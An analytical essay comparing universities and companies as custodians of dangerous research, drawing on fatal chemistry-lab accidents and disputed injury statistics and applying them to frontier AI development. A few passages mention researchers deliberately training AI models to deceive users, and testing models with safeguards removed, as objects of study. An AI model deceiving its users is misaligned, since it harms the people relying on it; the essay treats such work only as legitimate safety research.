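# Academic and commercial laboratories as custodians of dangerous AI research

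## The question, and the two kinds of laboratory it compares

Some research produces things that could do serious harm outside the laboratory, such as pathogens, toxic or explosive compounds and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models that can help their users break into computer networks. The custodian of such a thing is the institution that holds it and decides who may use it, how to guard it and whether to release it. Universities, companies and government laboratories all act as custodians. Chemists have argued for years over whether universities or companies do this more safely, and the same question now arises for AI.

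Chemists usually say that company laboratories are safer. Dorothy Zolandz, who directed the chemistry board of the US National Academies, said in Ceramic Industry's *How Does Academic Lab Safety Impact Your Workplace?* that "university labs have more frequent and more frequently serious accidents than industry". Zolandz called this anecdotal, and the US government was not tracking major accidents in academic laboratories at the time, so this is only a reputation unless records confirm it.

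AI research happens mostly in companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies built 87 and universities built one. If companies run safer laboratories for reasons that also apply outside chemistry, the most worrying AI research is already in the safer place. If those reasons are specific to chemistry, or to the kind of harm chemists mostly do (to themselves and the people working beside them), the good reputation of company laboratories offers little reassurance about AI.

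### What a custodian of AI research has to guard

Most AI research endangers nobody. Four kinds of work account for most of the worry, and the most expensive is training frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well, and developers do not know beforehand exactly which abilities it will have. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) gives this as the reason governments began to tie extra scrutiny to the amount of computation in a training run, with 10²⁶ operations as the common threshold. Officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even put it into use.

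Developers and outside evaluators also test models for dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or giving useful advice on making a pathogen. To test a model properly, they have to try to draw out its most dangerous behavior, often with the safeguards off, so the test itself must be contained. Other researchers deliberately build misbehaving models, much as a biologist grows a pathogen to study it. They might train a system to deceive its users, for instance, to learn how deception arises and whether anyone can detect it. Another line of work automates AI research itself, with AI systems designing, running and interpreting the experiments that lead to better AI systems. The fear is that each improvement will speed up the next, until people cannot check the results fast enough.

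A custodian of dangerous AI research has the same duties as a custodian of dangerous physical materials, though they work out differently in practice. It must prevent accidents and theft. The theft of a model is harder to notice than the theft of a vial, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The custodian must also decide on release. A developer can keep the weights and let other people's software send requests to its servers, as developers did with 45 of Stanford HAI's 95 models, or it can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them. The custodian must report trouble, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), because other laboratories can learn only from what they hear about. Finally, it must stop when the work turns out to be more dangerous than it looked. This last duty is probably the hardest to keep, since stopping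 costs money whether or not the danger was real.

### The academic laboratory

An academic laboratory is a research group in a university, usually led by one professor, the principal investigator, with students and postdoctoral researchers doing most of the work. *Safe Science* (2014), a National Research Council expert committee's report on safety in US university chemistry, compares the principal investigator to the owner of a small business, who raises the money, runs every function of the group and answers to no boss about safety. Presidents and provosts are more like mayors, who can send inspectors and on rare occasions close a shop, but who do not tell shopkeepers how to work. The principal investigator's nearest superior is the head of department, who typically serves three to five years before returning to being a colleague of the people they supervised, and so has a strong reason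 to avoid quarrels.

In academic laboratories, the people at the bench are still learning the job, and many are in their first research post. They depend on the professor's good opinion, and the committee thought this could keep them from raising questions about safety. They leave when the degree or fellowship ends. Some first-year students try about three laboratories before choosing one, spending between three weeks and three months in each. The professor is often elsewhere. The committee cites a 2007 survey in which US faculty spent 42 percent of their time on federal and institutional administrative requirements. Daily supervision therefore falls to postdoctoral researchers and senior students, who often lack the training or authority for it.

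A professor must raise a substantial part of an academic laboratory's money outside the university, mostly by competing for grants. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of applications in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%. They add that universities often treat winning grants as a mark of research excellence, so a professor needs them for promotion as well as for salaries and equipment. An academic laboratory closes when its professor retires, moves or runs out of money, and seldom because of safety problems. John Trant, a chemist at the University of Windsor in Canada, told the Chemical Institute of Canada that, as far as he and a colleague could see, nobody had ever lost eligibility for grants because of a safety record.

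*Safe Science* is about chemistry, but little in this description is specific to chemistry. A university computing group has the same kind of professor, the same turnover of students and the same need to win grants.

### The commercial laboratory

A commercial laboratory is a research unit that a company owns and staffs with its own employees. The term covers the companies that build frontier AI models as well as the research sites of chemical and drug firms.

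Trant's co-author Dana Ménard, a psychologist, told the Chemical Institute of Canada that a worker in a commercial laboratory reports to a manager, that manager to another, and so on up to a vice-president and the president. A university student reports an accident or a near miss to a professor or staff member, who has wide discretion over whether to report it further. In Scientific American's *Why does lab safety look different to chemists in academia*, the chemist who blogs as Chemjobber has the impression that staff also stay longer in companies. Executives fund commercial laboratories with money from revenue and investors, and they choose the projects and can end them. They may also close a laboratory, merge it into a product division or sell it, along with whatever it holds.

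Chemical companies have also had a long time to learn. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* credits several decades of incident reporting, data tracking and benchmarking with helping to cut deaths and serious incidents. Frontier AI companies resemble chemical companies in ownership and management but lack that history. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so arguments from the chemical industry to the AI industry apply evidence from old firms to young ones. AI companies' research is also closely tied to their products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes corporate research teams that have become tightly integrated with product teams and increasingly keep their findings inside the company.

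### How frontier AI moved to companies

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) attribute the move to the data, computing power and engineering talent that the newest models require and private firms have.

Computing power is the easiest to measure. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity then rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total by the end of 2025. Frontier developers do not use most of this capacity, since much of it serves other customers. Still, the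 largest developers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows are all companies or parts of companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four specialised chips at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more.

In 2024, Belfield expected the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, which no academic group could raise. The forecast depends on progress continuing to come mainly from more computation, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms could prove it wrong.

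Stanford HAI's count of 87 company models out of 95 comes from Epoch AI's database as of February 12, 2026, and later additions will change the totals. Five of the other models were joint work between companies and universities, and two came from other bodies. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as "notable" if it meets any one of several criteria: a new best result in its field, a large number of citations, historical importance, more than a million users a month, or a training cost above a million dollars. The user and cost criteria favour companies, so the definition explains some of the imbalance. It can hardly explain all of it, because a cheap university model could still qualify on citations or performance, and in 2025 almost none did.

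Researchers have moved to companies less completely than computing hardware has. Stanford HAI counts 288 new holders of AI doctorates in the United States and Canada who went to companies in 2024, about 63% of that year's graduates, and 145 who went to universities, about 32%. Companies took about as many as in 2022, when the number was 280, while universities took nearly twice as many, up from 79. Academics also still write most of the papers, with 68% of AI publications in 2024 against 11.5% from companies.

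Universities still do AI research, though no longer at the frontier. A group with four chips cannot train a frontier model, but it can download a smaller model whose weights are public, retrain it to deceive, and study what happens. Academic laboratories are therefore custodians of some dangerous AI research, chiefly misbehaving models and tests on models that others have released. Companies train the frontier models and do the most advanced work on automating AI research.

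### Two arguments

The case for companies starts from the accident record.

1. Academic laboratories have a worse safety record than commercial laboratories.
2. The cause is the way universities run them: independent professors, trainees who soon leave, and no chain of command for safety.
3. The same cause would act on dangerous AI research.
4. Therefore companies are safer custodians of dangerous AI research than universities.

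Zolandz reported the claim about the record as common opinion. The National Research Council's committee supports the claim about its cause, as do Ménard and Trant, who hold that academic freedom leaves safety to each researcher's own attitude. Ménard presents industry's clearer hierarchy as a hypothesis that people have proposed. None of them was writing about AI. The step from chemistry to AI, and so the conclusion, is a reconstruction of what a defender of companies could say.

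Such a defender could add evidence from AI itself. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve AI systems. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People are unlikely to guard against a hazard they cannot mention at work. But people can discuss a hazard without guarding against it, and the company participants also described massive commercial incentives and a push for rapid progress.

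The case against companies starts from who pays.

1. A company takes care over the harms it has to pay for, and less care over the rest.
2. The worst harms from AI would fall on outsiders, and the company responsible would not pay for most of them.
3. Competition raises the price of care, because a company that pauses to be careful loses ground to one that does not.
4. Therefore companies are not safe custodians of dangerous AI research.

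This argument is also a reconstruction, but more writers on AI defend its parts. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to see the risks of their products have economic reasons to play them down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at frontier companies are likely to prioritize short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom among competing companies and quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

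Few of these critics want to give the work to universities. They propose compulsory insurance, joint safety research among the companies, outside access to company data and, in Belfield's case, a public-private project. Chesterman and Loy say that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should judge and check the work of others. A policy manager in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) comes closest to arguing for universities. The manager distrusts companies' evidence about their own models and thinks academic institutions are the best home for research on human participants because they provide ethical oversight. Hosting that research is a much smaller job than keeping a frontier model.

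The two conclusions are compatible. Someone who accepts both arguments should conclude that companies are better custodians than universities but still unfit for the task.

The accident record in chemistry has at least two possible explanations. One is that companies take care to avoid harms they pay for. When an explosion injures a company chemist, the company loses the chemist's work and the equipment, and may face a claim for compensation. If that expense is why commercial laboratories are careful, the chain of command is only how executives act on it, and they would have much less reason to act when the victims are strangers. The other explanation is that hierarchy, long-serving staff and the habit of reporting produce care by themselves, in which case the care should extend to whatever the company handles, including AI models. Accident counts alone cannot separate these explanations,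 because commercial chemistry laboratories have both these management practices and the financial incentive.

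## Fatal accidents in university and company chemistry laboratories

The history of a single accident can show causes that accident counts leave out. The useful facts are what the hazard was, who knew of it, which precaution was missing and what the institution had already been told. One can then ask whether a company following its usual rules would have prevented a university's accident, or the reverse. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, caution that case studies are a collection of anecdotes, too weak a basis for general policy. They are good evidence of how an accident happened, but not of how often such accidents happen.

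### Sheri Sangji at UCLA

Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji was 22 when she started work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on October 13, 2008. She had received her bachelor's degree that May and was a paid research associate to Patrick Harran, an organic chemist who had moved his group to UCLA in July. By Harran's account, she spent about two thirds of her time setting up instruments and the rest making compounds. One of those compounds was vinyllithium, and the procedure used tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites by itself in air. Chemists keep such pyrophoric substances under nitrogen or another inert gas during transfer from bottle to flask.

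Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, investigated her death because she was an employee, not a student. The agency's *Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with Harran, his researchers, UCLA's safety staff and chemists at two companies.

On December 29, during the winter break, Sangji began repeating a reaction she had run once before, on October 17, this time at three times the scale. She needed 159.5 ml of tert-butyllithium and was drawing it in portions of about 53 ml with a 60 ml plastic syringe. During one draw the plunger came out of the barrel. The liquid spilled on her hands and torso and caught fire, as did her synthetic sweatshirt. She was not wearing a laboratory coat. She ran toward the door, away from the emergency shower. Wei Feng Chen, a postdoctoral researcher working nearby, wrapped his own coat around her until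 it also burned, then poured water over her from a sink. She had burns over about 43 percent of her body and died 18 days later.

*Learning From UCLA* (Kemsley, 2009), a reconstruction from public records, adds that Sangji knocked over an open flask of hexane, a flammable solvent not used in the experiment. Baudendistel found no open hexane in or around the hood, although Sangji told fire investigators that some had spilled on her clothes.

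The supplier, Sigma-Aldrich, publishes instructions for handling the reagent, and Sangji's method departed from them at nearly every step. Under the instructions, users clamp the bottle, insert a needle one to two feet long, and let gentle nitrogen pressure push the plunger back. Sangji's needle was about two inches long and could not reach the liquid in an upright bottle. She would have had to tip the bottle or lay it on its side, steadying it with one hand and pulling the plunger with the other. Pulling draws in air, which reacts with the liquid and can make the plunger stick. Reusing a syringe can also make the plunger stick, and people naturally respond by pulling harder.

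Chemists also have a rule of thumb that a syringe should hold twice the volume being moved, because a plunger is unstable near the end of its travel. By that rule, 53 ml called for a 100 ml syringe, a size that comes only in glass. For more than 50 ml, Sigma-Aldrich recommends a cannula, a tube with a needle at each end that carries the liquid under pressure from one closed vessel to another.

Harran knew how dangerous the reagent was, and told Baudendistel that drawing 50 ml into a 60 ml syringe was "pushing it", but he had never discussed the dangers with Sangji. He assumed that Paul Hurley, a senior postdoctoral researcher, had taught her, and he never checked. Hurley testified that he had probably helped her but could not remember doing so. Hurley may never have read the supplier's instructions. He seldom clamped the bottle, and he chose a syringe about as large as the volume he needed.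 In about one transfer in twenty the plunger was hard to pull, and he pulled a little harder. A few times it had come out completely, though probably never with a liquid that ignites in air.

Harran relied on Hurley for the training, and Hurley had already seen the failure that killed Sangji. Because the spills had done no harm, he treated them as minor slips rather than near misses that should be recorded. He left UCLA in November, the month before the fire. Harran described the group's technique as "lore" passed from one generation of chemists to the next, and Baudendistel noticed that Sangji had made largely the same errors as Hurley. That suggests she did receive some training but was taught a bad method.

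Harran disputed part of this account. He said that Sangji had worn a coat whenever he could remember seeing her in the laboratory, that she had handled a milder reagent well while he watched on her first day, and that he hoped none of his senior people would ever teach the technique she seemed to have used. He would have preferred the cannula. But he had also told UCLA's fire marshals that he thought she had done the procedure successfully three times, and her notebook shows it only once before the day of the fire.

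On October 30, two months before the fire, UCLA's chemical safety officer, Michael Wheatley, inspected the group's rooms on a day when Sangji was at work. He recorded that people were not wearing eye protection, gloves or laboratory coats. On November 5 he wrote to Harran to arrange a meeting. Harran asked to wait until the group had left its overcrowded temporary rooms, and Wheatley agreed, although UCLA's rules generally gave a professor 30 days to correct such faults. The group moved in early January, after the fire. Harran later said he had doubted the finding because Wheatley had told his student that coats were not compulsory.

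The safety office knew that researchers in virtually every UCLA laboratory worked without lab coats. Baudendistel found that the office regarded this as "part of the culture". William Peck, a former manager of chemical safety there, said that if the professors did not make researchers wear protective clothing, nobody did.

In November 2007 a UCLA graduate student working without a lab coat knocked over a container of ethanol beside a lit burner and spent about a week in a burn unit. UCLA did not report the accident to the state. Cal/OSHA learned of it nearly two years later, when one of its investigators reviewed UCLA's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*. On December 22, 2008, a reaction vessel exploded in front of another student, who wore ordinary glasses and no lab coat or gloves. Baudendistel lists this accident as unreported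 too.

The 2007 accident is more damaging to UCLA than the later one, which left the university only a week at Christmas to act. Neal Langerman, a former head of the American Chemical Society's safety division, told the Los Angeles Times that a report in 2007 might have led to better training and supervision and so saved Sangji, though nobody can know. Working without a laboratory coat was a hard habit to break. When Baudendistel interviewed the student from the 2007 fire in September 2009, the student was at his bench without one.

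Prosecutors charged Harran and the Regents, the university's governing board, on December 27, 2011. The complaint alleged that they had failed to provide proper training, correct unsafe conditions in time and require suitable clothing, according to UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2012). The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the prosecution was thought to be the first US criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory.

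Prosecutors dropped the case against the Regents in July 2012 after the university agreed to a long list of safety measures and a scholarship in Sangji's name, as the Center for Public Integrity reported. Harran, who faced four felony counts, reached an agreement in June 2014 that would spare him prosecution if he met conditions for five years, including teaching summer chemistry courses and doing 800 hours of community service. On September 6, 2018, a judge found that he had met them and dismissed the charges nine months early, over the district attorney's objections, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs, called the death "a tragedy but not a crime". The case never reached a jury, so no court decided whether running a laboratory in this way is a crime.

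### The same chemist in a company

For about four months before she joined UCLA, Sangji worked at Norac Pharma, a company in Azusa, near Los Angeles. Norac issued her five laboratory coats and required coats and eye protection in its laboratories at all times. She learned each new task by watching her supervisor do it, then doing it herself with the supervisor present. After that, she worked only from procedures the supervisor had designed or approved. She was never in the laboratory without a more experienced chemist. Norac did not give her pyrophoric reagents, but she was using one four days into her job at UCLA.

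Her supervisor and Norac's president gave this account after her death and had good reason to present their company well. But the personnel file that Baudendistel subpoenaed fits their account, including the three safety meetings she attended.

Other companies had similar habits. Mark Potyen, a Sigma-Aldrich chemist, told Baudendistel that many of the firm's operators also had only an undergraduate degree. Trainers demonstrated the transfer and supervised each newcomer until they were proficient. The minimum clothing for a syringe transfer was a fire-resistant coat. Hurley, who was working at the drug company Gilead when he testified, said that nearly everywhere he had worked except Gilead, some people had worn coats and others had not. Anna Davis, a chemist at Dow who had trained at two US universities, told Kemsley that the professors she worked for took safety seriously, but that the culture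 varied too much between academic groups.

Ordinary company rules would very probably have saved Sangji. She would have had someone beside her, the right syringe and a flame-resistant coat. The comparison with Norac is unusually clean because the chemist and her inexperience are the same and only the institution differs. But it does not show why Norac was careful. Norac would have had to pay for an injury to her, and it also had a supervisor whose job was to watch her, so liability and supervision both remain possible explanations for companies' good record.

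Much of this should carry over to AI. A university group that builds deceptive models also has a professor who is often away and a senior student who teaches newcomers from memory. A rule about which machines the model may run on could lapse as the rule about coats did. The parallel is weaker for frontier models. Sangji's reagent came from a manufacturer that had long experience with it and published directions for its use, whereas the developer of a new frontier model has to write the directions while still finding out what the model can do.

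### The unwritten limit at Texas Tech

On January 7, 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers in an explosion that also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. He survived. The federal Chemical Safety Board's report, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, traces the failure much further up the institution than most accounts of laboratory accidents do.

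The student worked on a project, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, that made new explosive compounds to learn how to detect them. He was in his fifth year of graduate study and had worked with explosives for about a year, with no formal training, only his own reading. The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch. They had told some of the students and assumed that senior students would tell the rest. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", perhaps 200 to 300 milligrams.

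For about a month, an older student and a first-year student had been making a nickel hydrazine perchlorate compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. Each test used up some of the compound, and they worried that one batch might differ from the next. A single large batch would solve both problems, so they made about 10 grams, a hundred times the 100-milligram limit. No rule at any level of the university required them to ask the professors first. They had found that small amounts damp with water or hexane did not explode when struck, and they expected a large batch to behave the same way. The older student put about half the batch in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir it once more without them, and it detonated.

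The group had already had two warnings, about three years before. In the first, a reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. It grew louder when a student took it out of its ice bath on a colleague's advice, and she ran away in fright. The group concluded that a student should stay to inform the emergency services. In the second, a student confused the units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The professor found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller, safer portions. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen. Nobody reported it outside the research groups or wrote down a rule about batch size.

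The university had modeled its written safety plan on a federal standard that deals mainly with poisoning and other harm from exposure to chemicals. The plan required written procedures and prior approval for work with carcinogens but not with explosives. The funder's agreement set conditions for research on people and animals but none specific to explosives. Inspectors from the safety office often found violations but could only advise.

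A chemical company would probably have caught the increase to 10 grams. For more than 30 years, the industry has used formal hazard evaluations, in which people work through the ways a process could go wrong before they run it. It also uses a practice called management of change, which requires anyone who wants to depart from an approved procedure to submit the change for review first. Either practice would have put the larger batch before someone who knew about explosives.

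The Board doubted that universities could copy these methods without changing them, because a chemical plant makes a few products within fixed limits while a research group constantly changes its experiments. It found no published guidance for hazard evaluation in research laboratories. But laboratories needed no special method to set a written limit and require researchers to ask before exceeding it. After the accident, a panel of outside experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for every university on the project, following US Navy guidance that this amount can cause injuries but not permanent ones. The Texas Tech professors thought that was too risky and set their own limit at 50 milligrams, this time in writing.

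### Yale, Hawaii, Beijing and Sussex

Other university accidents also involved a known hazard and a precaution that the institution left to individuals. In April 2011 Michele Dufault, a Yale undergraduate close to graduation, was working alone at night in a machine shop in the chemistry building when a lathe caught her hair and killed her. Federal inspectors later criticized the lathe's lack of guards, and Yale disputed their findings. Under Norac's rule that a junior chemist never works without a more experienced person present, someone would have been close enough to switch off the lathe.

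Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii, lost an arm in March 2016 when a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. She had been preparing the mixture to feed bacteria. A small explosion had already occurred inside a similar, smaller vessel, and she had felt static shocks from the equipment, but the work continued. The missing precaution was a rule to stop the experiment after an unexplained explosion until someone had found the cause.

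In December 2018 three students at Beijing Jiaotong University died while mixing magnesium powder with phosphoric acid for wastewater research. Official investigators concluded that sparks from the mixer ignited hydrogen given off by the reaction, and that a cloud of magnesium dust then exploded. They also found that the laboratory had broken the rules on buying and storing hazardous materials. A company with a central purchasing office might have questioned the order, though company staff can also bypass such an office.

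Universities can make their laboratories safer without becoming companies. In the late 1980s an apparatus exploded at the University of Sussex in England and drove a piece of metal into the abdomen of a graduate student, who recovered and finished his doctorate. Britain's recently created workplace safety agency made this its first prosecution, and the university pleaded guilty to failing to make a proper risk assessment, which was not yet common practice in university research. Tom Welton, head of chemistry at Imperial College London, told Kemsley that the first risk assessments afterwards were mainly a legal defense. By 2009 his department had reduced them to a table on the left-hand page of every notebook, facing the experimental notes, and British chemistry students began filling them in during their first undergraduate laboratory course.

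The Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead recruited students and postdoctoral researchers to help write the rules they would have to follow. Rick Danheiser, who chaired its chemistry safety committee, thought this was the key to getting people to comply. These are the universities' own accounts and include no accident figures, but they are evidence against the idea that a professor's independence makes such rules impossible.

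### Karen Wetterhahn at Dartmouth

On August 14, 1996, Karen Wetterhahn, a Dartmouth College professor who specialized in the toxic effects of metals, spilled a few drops of dimethylmercury from a pipette onto her gloved hand. Chemists then used this extremely poisonous liquid as a reference standard for measuring other mercury compounds. She was wearing latex gloves and working in a fume hood, as the standard precautions required. She saw no immediate danger, so she cleaned up before taking the gloves off. About three months later she began to have abdominal pain and lose weight. In January 1997 her balance and speech began to fail, and tests showed severe mercury poisoning. She died on June 8, 1997.

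After Karen Wetterhahn's accident, her colleagues tested various safety gloves and found that dimethylmercury passes through most of them in seconds. It can go through latex and into the skin within about 15 seconds. There had been no warning about this, so chemists did not yet know they needed better gloves.

Company rules would not have saved her, because a supervisor at Norac would have checked that she was wearing gloves, and she was. A rule against relying on a barrier until someone had tested it against the substance in question might have saved her, but neither universities nor companies were applying such a rule to this compound. The remedy came through publication. Her colleagues warned other chemists in print while she was still alive, and in 1998 the federal workplace safety agency advised chemists to avoid the compound where possible and to wear plastic-laminate gloves when they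 could not.

Discipline and knowledge are therefore separate protections, and companies' advantage over UCLA and Texas Tech was mostly one of discipline. Discipline helps a great deal when the danger is familiar. Some dangers in AI are familiar, such as theft of model weights, and a well-run company should handle those better than a loosely run university group. Others are closer to the one Wetterhahn faced. A developer can run every test it has on a new model and still miss an ability that nobody thought to test for, and strict management does not prevent that. Outside testers who look for different things might help, as might developers publishing what surprised them.

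### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, in Jacksonville, Florida, was a small manufacturer despite its name. It made a gasoline additive in batches in a reactor of about 9,000 liters. On December 19, 2007, the reactor exploded, killing four people, including a co-owner, and injuring 32 others. Twenty-eight of the injured worked at nearby businesses.

The first stage of the process gave off heat, which operators removed by running city water through a jacket around the reactor, with no backup cooling. On that day the cooling failed, and the temperature climbed until the sodium in the mixture began to react with the solvent. This second reaction released far more heat than the reactor's relief system could handle. The owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had developed the process in small laboratory tests and did not know about the second reaction.

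The owners could have discovered the danger. Several early batches had overheated unexpectedly, and a consulting engineer had advised a formal study of how the process could fail. Federal investigators found no sign that the company had done one. The 175th batch exploded, and the many successful batches before it may have persuaded the owners that the process was safe. Like the students at Texas Tech, they relied on experience that did not cover the conditions that hurt them. Such a study would have been routine at a large chemical company and would probably have shown that the process needed a second source of cooling.

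University rules would have done no better, because a plan like Texas Tech's, which did not address explosion hazards, would also have missed the danger. But the smaller scale of university work would have limited the harm. A chemistry department would have run the same reaction in a flask, where a runaway can maim the student beside it but is unlikely to injure people in the next building. Academic AI groups have a little of this protection because they have few chips. Frontier companies work at the largest scale and, like T2, put people outside the company at risk.

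T2 also weakens the assumption that a company has a chain of command. Its owners ran the process themselves and had no superior to insist on the study they had skipped. Their position was much like that of a principal investigator, whom the National Research Council's committee compared to the owner of a small business. Sangji had been safer at Norac because an experienced chemist was involved in deciding whether she should go ahead. Neither T2's owners nor Harran had anyone in that role. Frontier AI companies have plenty of managers, so their junior staff are probably supervised at least as well as Norac's. But the people at the top decide whether to train a more powerful model, and a chain of command does little to restrain them.

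## Accident rates and what they count

People who think company laboratories are safer often cite the claim that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. Executives of three chemical companies, Dow, DuPont and Corning, made the claim in a 2013 letter to Chemical & Engineering News. In a passage that Chemjobber reprinted, they called the facts "unequivocal" and credited them to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

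Jyllian Kemsley, the journalist who had reconstructed the UCLA fire, asked the executives and Lori Seiler, a safety manager at Dow, what the number measured. It compared the injury and illness rate for entire academic institutions with the rate for all of Dow, so the academic rate included groundskeepers and dining-hall staff as well as researchers. Kemsley rejected the figure but agreed with the executives that academic chemistry needed reform.

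Seiler added that Dow's research laboratories had about the same injury rate per employee as the rest of the company, so Dow's overall rate is a fair stand-in for the rate in its laboratories. Nobody has shown the same for universities. Ménard and Trant cite a study of Iowa State University in which laboratory accidents made up only 18.4% of recorded incidents from 2001 to 2014. If other universities are similar, the academic rate in the comparison mostly reflects accidents in kitchens, grounds and workshops.

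The true ratio for laboratories could therefore be well below 11. It could also be higher, because workplace safety law protects employees, and many people who work in academic laboratories are not employees. Slate pointed out in 2009 that the law left out undergraduates, graduate students and research fellows on outside stipends, so a burn to one of them might never enter the statistics. However, a graduate student in the University of California system wrote on Chemjobber's blog that the university treated its graduate students as employees. Dow is also a single, very large company, and may not represent the rest of the chemical industry, which included T2 Laboratories.

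The correction was repeated less widely than the claim. The science writer Jon Evans repeated the 11-times figure in Chemistry World without it. *Implementation of Chemical Health, Safety, and Environmental Risk Assessment in Laboratories*, a later paper about university laboratories, wrongly described the letter as an OSHA survey. In 2015 a doctoral student in Texas tried to check the figure by asking a mailing list of chemical safety specialists. Tung (2015) traced it back to the letter and doubted that accurate accident statistics existed. In another reply, *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*, Peter Ashbrook (2015) of the University of Illinois said he had found no facts to support even a ratio of ten.

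William Banholzer of Dow, who signed the letter, had tweeted a different ratio, 7 to 1, three months earlier. James Kaufman, president of the Laboratory Safety Institute, a training organization, told Slate that accidents were "hundreds of times" more frequent in academic laboratories, though the same article said that nobody kept comprehensive national statistics. Later, in Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs*, published after the Texas Tech explosion, he said only that surveys found incidents to be much more common in academic settings.

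The ratio that looks most official comes from an R&D World article, which wrongly credits the Chemical Safety Board's Texas Tech report with finding that academic accidents happen ten to fifty times more often than accidents in the chemical industry. The report neither gives that figure nor compares the accident rates of universities and companies, and the Board complained that no nationwide system for tracking laboratory incidents existed.

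The estimates range from 7 to several hundred. They don't all measure the same thing, and most are probably not measurements. But they agree on the direction of the difference and come from people who have seen many laboratories, so they are still some evidence. One of Chemjobber's readers had seen one person die and another badly injured in academia, and nothing worse than minor problems in industry, but attributed this to luck.

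### The American count

The Board's 2011 report mentioned "preliminary information" on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001. Ménard and Trant put the toll at 87 evacuations, 96 serious injuries and three deaths.

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of activity that produced them, such as the number of people at work or the hours they worked. Ten injuries are far more alarming among 100 chemists than among 100,000. The same Board report estimates that over 110,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers worked in academic laboratories, a figure that could serve as the denominator. Twelve accidents a year among 110,000 people is about 0.01 per 100 people. For comparison, scientific research and development services, an industry made up largely of companies, had 1.2 recordable incidents per 100 full-time employees in 2009, according to US Bureau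 of Labor Statistics figures quoted in Ceramic Industry.

These numbers can't be compared directly because they count different kinds of accident. Employers have to record fairly ordinary injuries, whereas the Board mostly hears of accidents bad enough to reach the news or an emergency line. The resulting rates make universities look about a hundred times safer than companies, which is implausible. A fair comparison would count the same kind of event and divide by the same kind of activity for both institutions.

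The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's count is also incomplete. Its *Laboratory Incidents*, a list covering January 2001 to July 2018, states that the agency did not verify every entry and may have missed others. It omits the two accidents before Sangji's that UCLA had failed to report. The list includes incidents at schools, companies, government laboratories and a church where a chemistry demonstration went wrong.

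Deaths are the hardest accidents to overlook, and most of those on this list happened at companies. Of the ten deaths, eight were at companies, one (Sangji's) was at a university and one was at an Army laboratory. One of the company deaths was at a Dow site in Massachusetts in October 2013, about five months after the executives' letter. Concluding from these counts that company laboratories are deadlier would repeat the executives' mistake in reverse, because this list has no denominator either. Four of the eight also died at T2 when a production reactor exploded, not in a laboratory experiment. The list leaves out Michele Dufault, who was killed by a lathe at Yale, presumably because her death involved no chemicals. Ménard and Trant report three academic deaths, so they must have used a different definition or different records.

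Later writers have assigned the 120 accidents to different periods. Undark's *Warning* places them in the decade before the 2011 report, which works out to at least one significant incident a month. AIChE gives the same 120 for 2001 to 2018, with 99 serious injuries, which would mean one accident every seven or eight weeks. The two counts cannot both be right, because the Board's list includes dozens of university incidents from after the report was published.

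Even a complete academic count would mix teaching and research laboratories. The only proper multi-institution study that Ménard and Trant could find examined 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984. Of these, 81% happened in teaching laboratories and 13% in research laboratories. Companies do not run introductory chemistry courses, so comparing all academic accidents with company accidents would largely compare undergraduates in class with professional chemists.

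### Accidents that nobody reports

Regulators can count only the accidents that someone reports to them. In the studies Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25 to 38% of laboratory personnel had been in an accident or suffered an injury that they did not report to their supervisor or principal investigator. Because this is a share of people rather than accidents, it can't be used to estimate how many accidents the official totals miss. It does show that many accidents go unreported before a professor can decide whether to tell the safety office.

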